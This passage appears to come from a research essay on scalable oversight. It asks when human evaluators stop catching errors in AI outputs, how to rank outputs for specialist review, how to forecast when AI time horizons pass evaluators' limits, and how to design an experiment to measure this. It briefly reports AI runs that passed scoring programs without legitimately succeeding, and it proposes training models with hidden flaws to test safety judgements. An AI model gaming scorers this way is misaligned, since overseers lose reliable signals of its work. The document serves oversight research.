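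Trends are also clearest for the work that least needs human oversight. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three metrics concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers, and warned that harder-to-check tasks may not have sped up as much. The data are much cruder for work that needs judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff rated AI-designed tests "clearly below the bar" a year ago and now rate tests designed by newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". Nobody can say how many more improvements of this size it would take for the tests to become too sophisticated for the staff to judge. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

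Choosing outputs for extra review is much less demanding. If a team has 500 outputs and specialists have time for 50, it only needs to put the outputs in a rough order. The measure's scale doesn't need equal steps, and the team doesn't need the exact miss rate. But the measure does have to differ between outputs of the same task, and the team has to be able to calculate it quickly without knowing the right verdict. Completion time fails because it gives the same value to every attempt at a task. Disagreement between AI models and an estimate of how many kinds of error the usual checks would reveal both meet these requirements. A reviewer's unusually low rating of their own thoroughness can also prompt a second review.

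Even a weak measure can help a team choose which outputs specialists should review. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 25 of the 500 outputs contain an error that ordinary reviewers missed. Specialists who review 50 outputs at random would see 2.5 of these on average. If such errors are twice as common among the 50 outputs that rank highest on the measure, specialists who review those will see five. The team should still pick some outputs at random, because specialists who never review low-ranked outputs can't find out which errors the measure misses.

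For training labels, a developer needs more than the order. The share of wrong labels also has to be low, and to stay low after the model has learned from the labels. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that on METR's tasks longer than eight hours, at least 16% of the runs that the scoring programs had passed turned out on review not to be legitimate successes. A developer who had used those scores as training labels would have rewarded cheating in about one in six of the passed runs.

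The generation-verification gap and checking cost are the natural measures for choosing these tasks, because training needs many labels and each has to be cheap. But a check can be much faster than doing the task and still be inaccurate, so the developer also has to compare a sample of labels with the ground truth before and after training.

High disagreement among experts can show that a task won't supply good labels, but agreement isn't enough to show that the labels are good, because the experts may share a mistake. Completion time hardly matters, since a task that takes a person a week can supply good labels if a reliable program scores it, and a ten-minute task can supply bad ones.

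### A forecast with a date

Suppose that evaluators fail on tasks that take a skilled human 40 hours, and that the best AI has a time horizon of 16 hours. A forecaster wants to know when AI will be able to do half of the tasks that people can't check. If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the answer is:

days = log2(limit ÷ horizon) × doubling time

The limit is 2.5 times the horizon, so the horizon has to double about 1.32 times to reach it. METR puts the doubling time since 2023 at 130.8 days, so this would take 173 days. Counting from December 5, 2026, the horizon would reach the limit in late May 2027.

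Such a precise date is misleading, because METR measured only the doubling time. The limit of 40 hours is an invention, and so is the assumption that it stays where it is. Better tools might raise the limit as AI improves, or the AI's errors might become harder to see and lower it. If the limit doubles g times whenever the horizon doubles once, the formula becomes:

days = log2(limit ÷ horizon) × doubling time ÷ (1 − g)

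A g of 0 gives a flat line, like the one in Leike's graph. With a g of −1, the limit halves each time the horizon doubles. The table gives the number of days for three limits and three slopes, with the same horizon and doubling time throughout.

| Limit today | Limit falls (g = −1) | Limit stays fixed (g = 0) | Limit rises (g = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 21 | 42 | 84 |
| 40 hours | 86 | 173 | 346 |
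| 160 hours | 217 | 435 | 869 |

The answers run from three weeks to more than two years. With a g of 1, the limit rises as fast as the horizon, so the horizon never reaches it. If the limit stays fixed at 8 hours, the horizon passed it 131 days ago. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time, 107 to 161 days, only moves the original answer between 141 and 213 days. The answer therefore depends far more on the numbers nobody has measured than on the uncertainty in METR's doubling time.

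Even the doubling time depends on the period chosen. METR also gives 196.5 days for the whole period since 2019 and 88.6 days since 2024, which would change the forecast to 260 or 117 days. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a more recent METR estimate that AI abilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. If growth in time horizons sped up by the same factor, the 88.6-day doubling time would fall to about 44 days and the forecast to 59 days. Naam, however, finds that the length of internal tasks that OpenAI's models did with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

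The starting horizon is no more certain. METR considered its tasks able to measure horizons reliably only up to sixteen hours, so the true horizon of the best current AI on those tasks is probably longer. ErnestScribbler calculates that if METR's human times were all off by as much as individual people differ, horizons would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, or 157 days, although the same error might also shift the limit and partly cancel this effect.

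On other kinds of work, the horizon is much shorter. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs trained models. If the overall horizon on this work is about three hours, a 40-hour limit is 3.7 doublings away, or 489 days. To choose between the two horizons, a forecaster would have to decide which set of tasks is more like the work in question, and would also need a limit measured on that kind of work.

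The date also means less than it seems to because, by assumption, people already can't check 40-hour tasks. On that date, AI begins to do half of them correctly, which might tempt organisations to hand them over. Some will do so earlier, when more of the results are wrong, and others will wait until the AI succeeds nine times in ten, when there will be fewer errors to miss.

### The experiment that would settle it

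To replace the invented limit with a measured one, and to compare the measures fairly, researchers would need one experiment that covers them all. It could go like this:

1. Choose several fields, such as software, accounting, contract law and physics. In each, include long tasks that are quick to check and short tasks that are slow to check, as well as the more usual combinations. Without them, completion time and checking cost would rise together, and nobody could tell which one mattered.
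2. Have AIs of different ability do the tasks, and keep the errors they make by themselves. Separate teams of specialists, with far more time than the evaluators will get, establish which outputs are wrong.
3. Record every measure before any evaluator gives a verdict. Some people do the tasks against the clock, others say how hard the tasks look, and experts who take no further part give independent verdicts so that the researchers can calculate disagreement.
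4. Have the same evaluators judge outputs of every length and from every AI in their field, within a realistic budget. Some outputs should go to all the evaluators in the field, so that the researchers can separate difficult errors from weak evaluators.
5. Publish each measure's predictions, then score them on tasks that played no part in fitting the curves.

Nguyen and Fithian's work on AI success is a good model for the last step. They divided METR's 79 families of similar tasks into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. One of their scores was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted chance and what happened, so lower is better. A measure that predicts an 80% chance that the evaluator will catch an error scores 0.04 if the evaluator catches it and 0.64 if not.

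Another of their scores depends only on which side of a threshold a prediction falls, which suits oversight well. If a team accepts a 30% miss rate, the threshold is 70% detection. A measure loses 0.7 points when it predicts detection above the threshold and the error is missed, and 0.3 points when it predicts detection below the threshold and the error is caught. A false reassurance therefore counts more than twice as much as a needless warning.

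Researchers should decide what to leave out based on the measure's purpose. To test a measure for choosing outputs, they can leave out some tasks in a familiar field. To test it for forecasting, they should leave out the newest AI, and then a whole field, because a forecaster has to make predictions about both new AI and new fields.

The number of verdicts required depends on how steeply detection falls. To get the date right to within one doubling, researchers have to get the limit right to within a factor of two. If the limit is the length at which people catch half the errors, and detection follows the steeper of the two invented curves used to explain the regression test, they have to measure detection at that length to within about 7 percentage points. That takes about 170 verdicts on wrong outputs. On the shallower curve, they have to measure it to within 2 points, which takes about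 2,300 verdicts. At five hours per check, the totals are 850 and 11,500 hours. Both are underestimates because verdicts on the same error aren't independent.

Using natural errors limits what the experiment can cover. The specialists will overlook some of them, so the measured miss rate will probably be too low, especially for the best-hidden errors. For safety judgements, the specialists may have no way to establish the truth. Instead, one team could train models with hidden flaws, mix them with sound models, and have other teams judge which are safe. However, natural flaws might look quite different from the ones the team trained in.

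### Combining the measures

Since each measure captures something different, a formula that used several might predict better than any one alone. In its simplest form, it would give each measure a weight:

log-odds of detection = a − b₁ × log10(completion time) − b₂ × log10(checking time needed ÷ time available) − …

The formula may overfit, which means that it matches chance features of the data and then fails on new tasks. The comparison table is an extreme case because only three of its tasks have a known result. A formula with a constant and two weights could match all three exactly with almost any two measures. With more data, the problem is less obvious but still there. In an ordinary linear regression, seven columns of random numbers would "explain" on average 24% of the variation with 30 tasks and about 2% with 300.

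METR has run into this problem with far simpler formulas. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compares several ways of predicting how AIs do on families of tasks left out of the fit. METR's standard method gives each AI its own slope, which always fits the original data at least as well as a single shared slope. But the shared slope predicted the left-out tasks better, even though METR had over 200 tasks and several attempts at each. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR also gained nothing from fitting a separate flexible curve to each AI, while their own flexible curve, which all the AIs share, improved the predictions.

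An oversight experiment would have fewer tasks than that and more measures, so its researchers should begin with two or three measures and commit to them in advance. Two sensible choices are checking time relative to the budget and the share of known errors that the usual checks reveal, because an evaluator can miss an error either by running out of time or by finishing without running the test that would have exposed it. The researchers should keep a further measure in the formula only if it improves predictions on left-out tasks by more than chance would.
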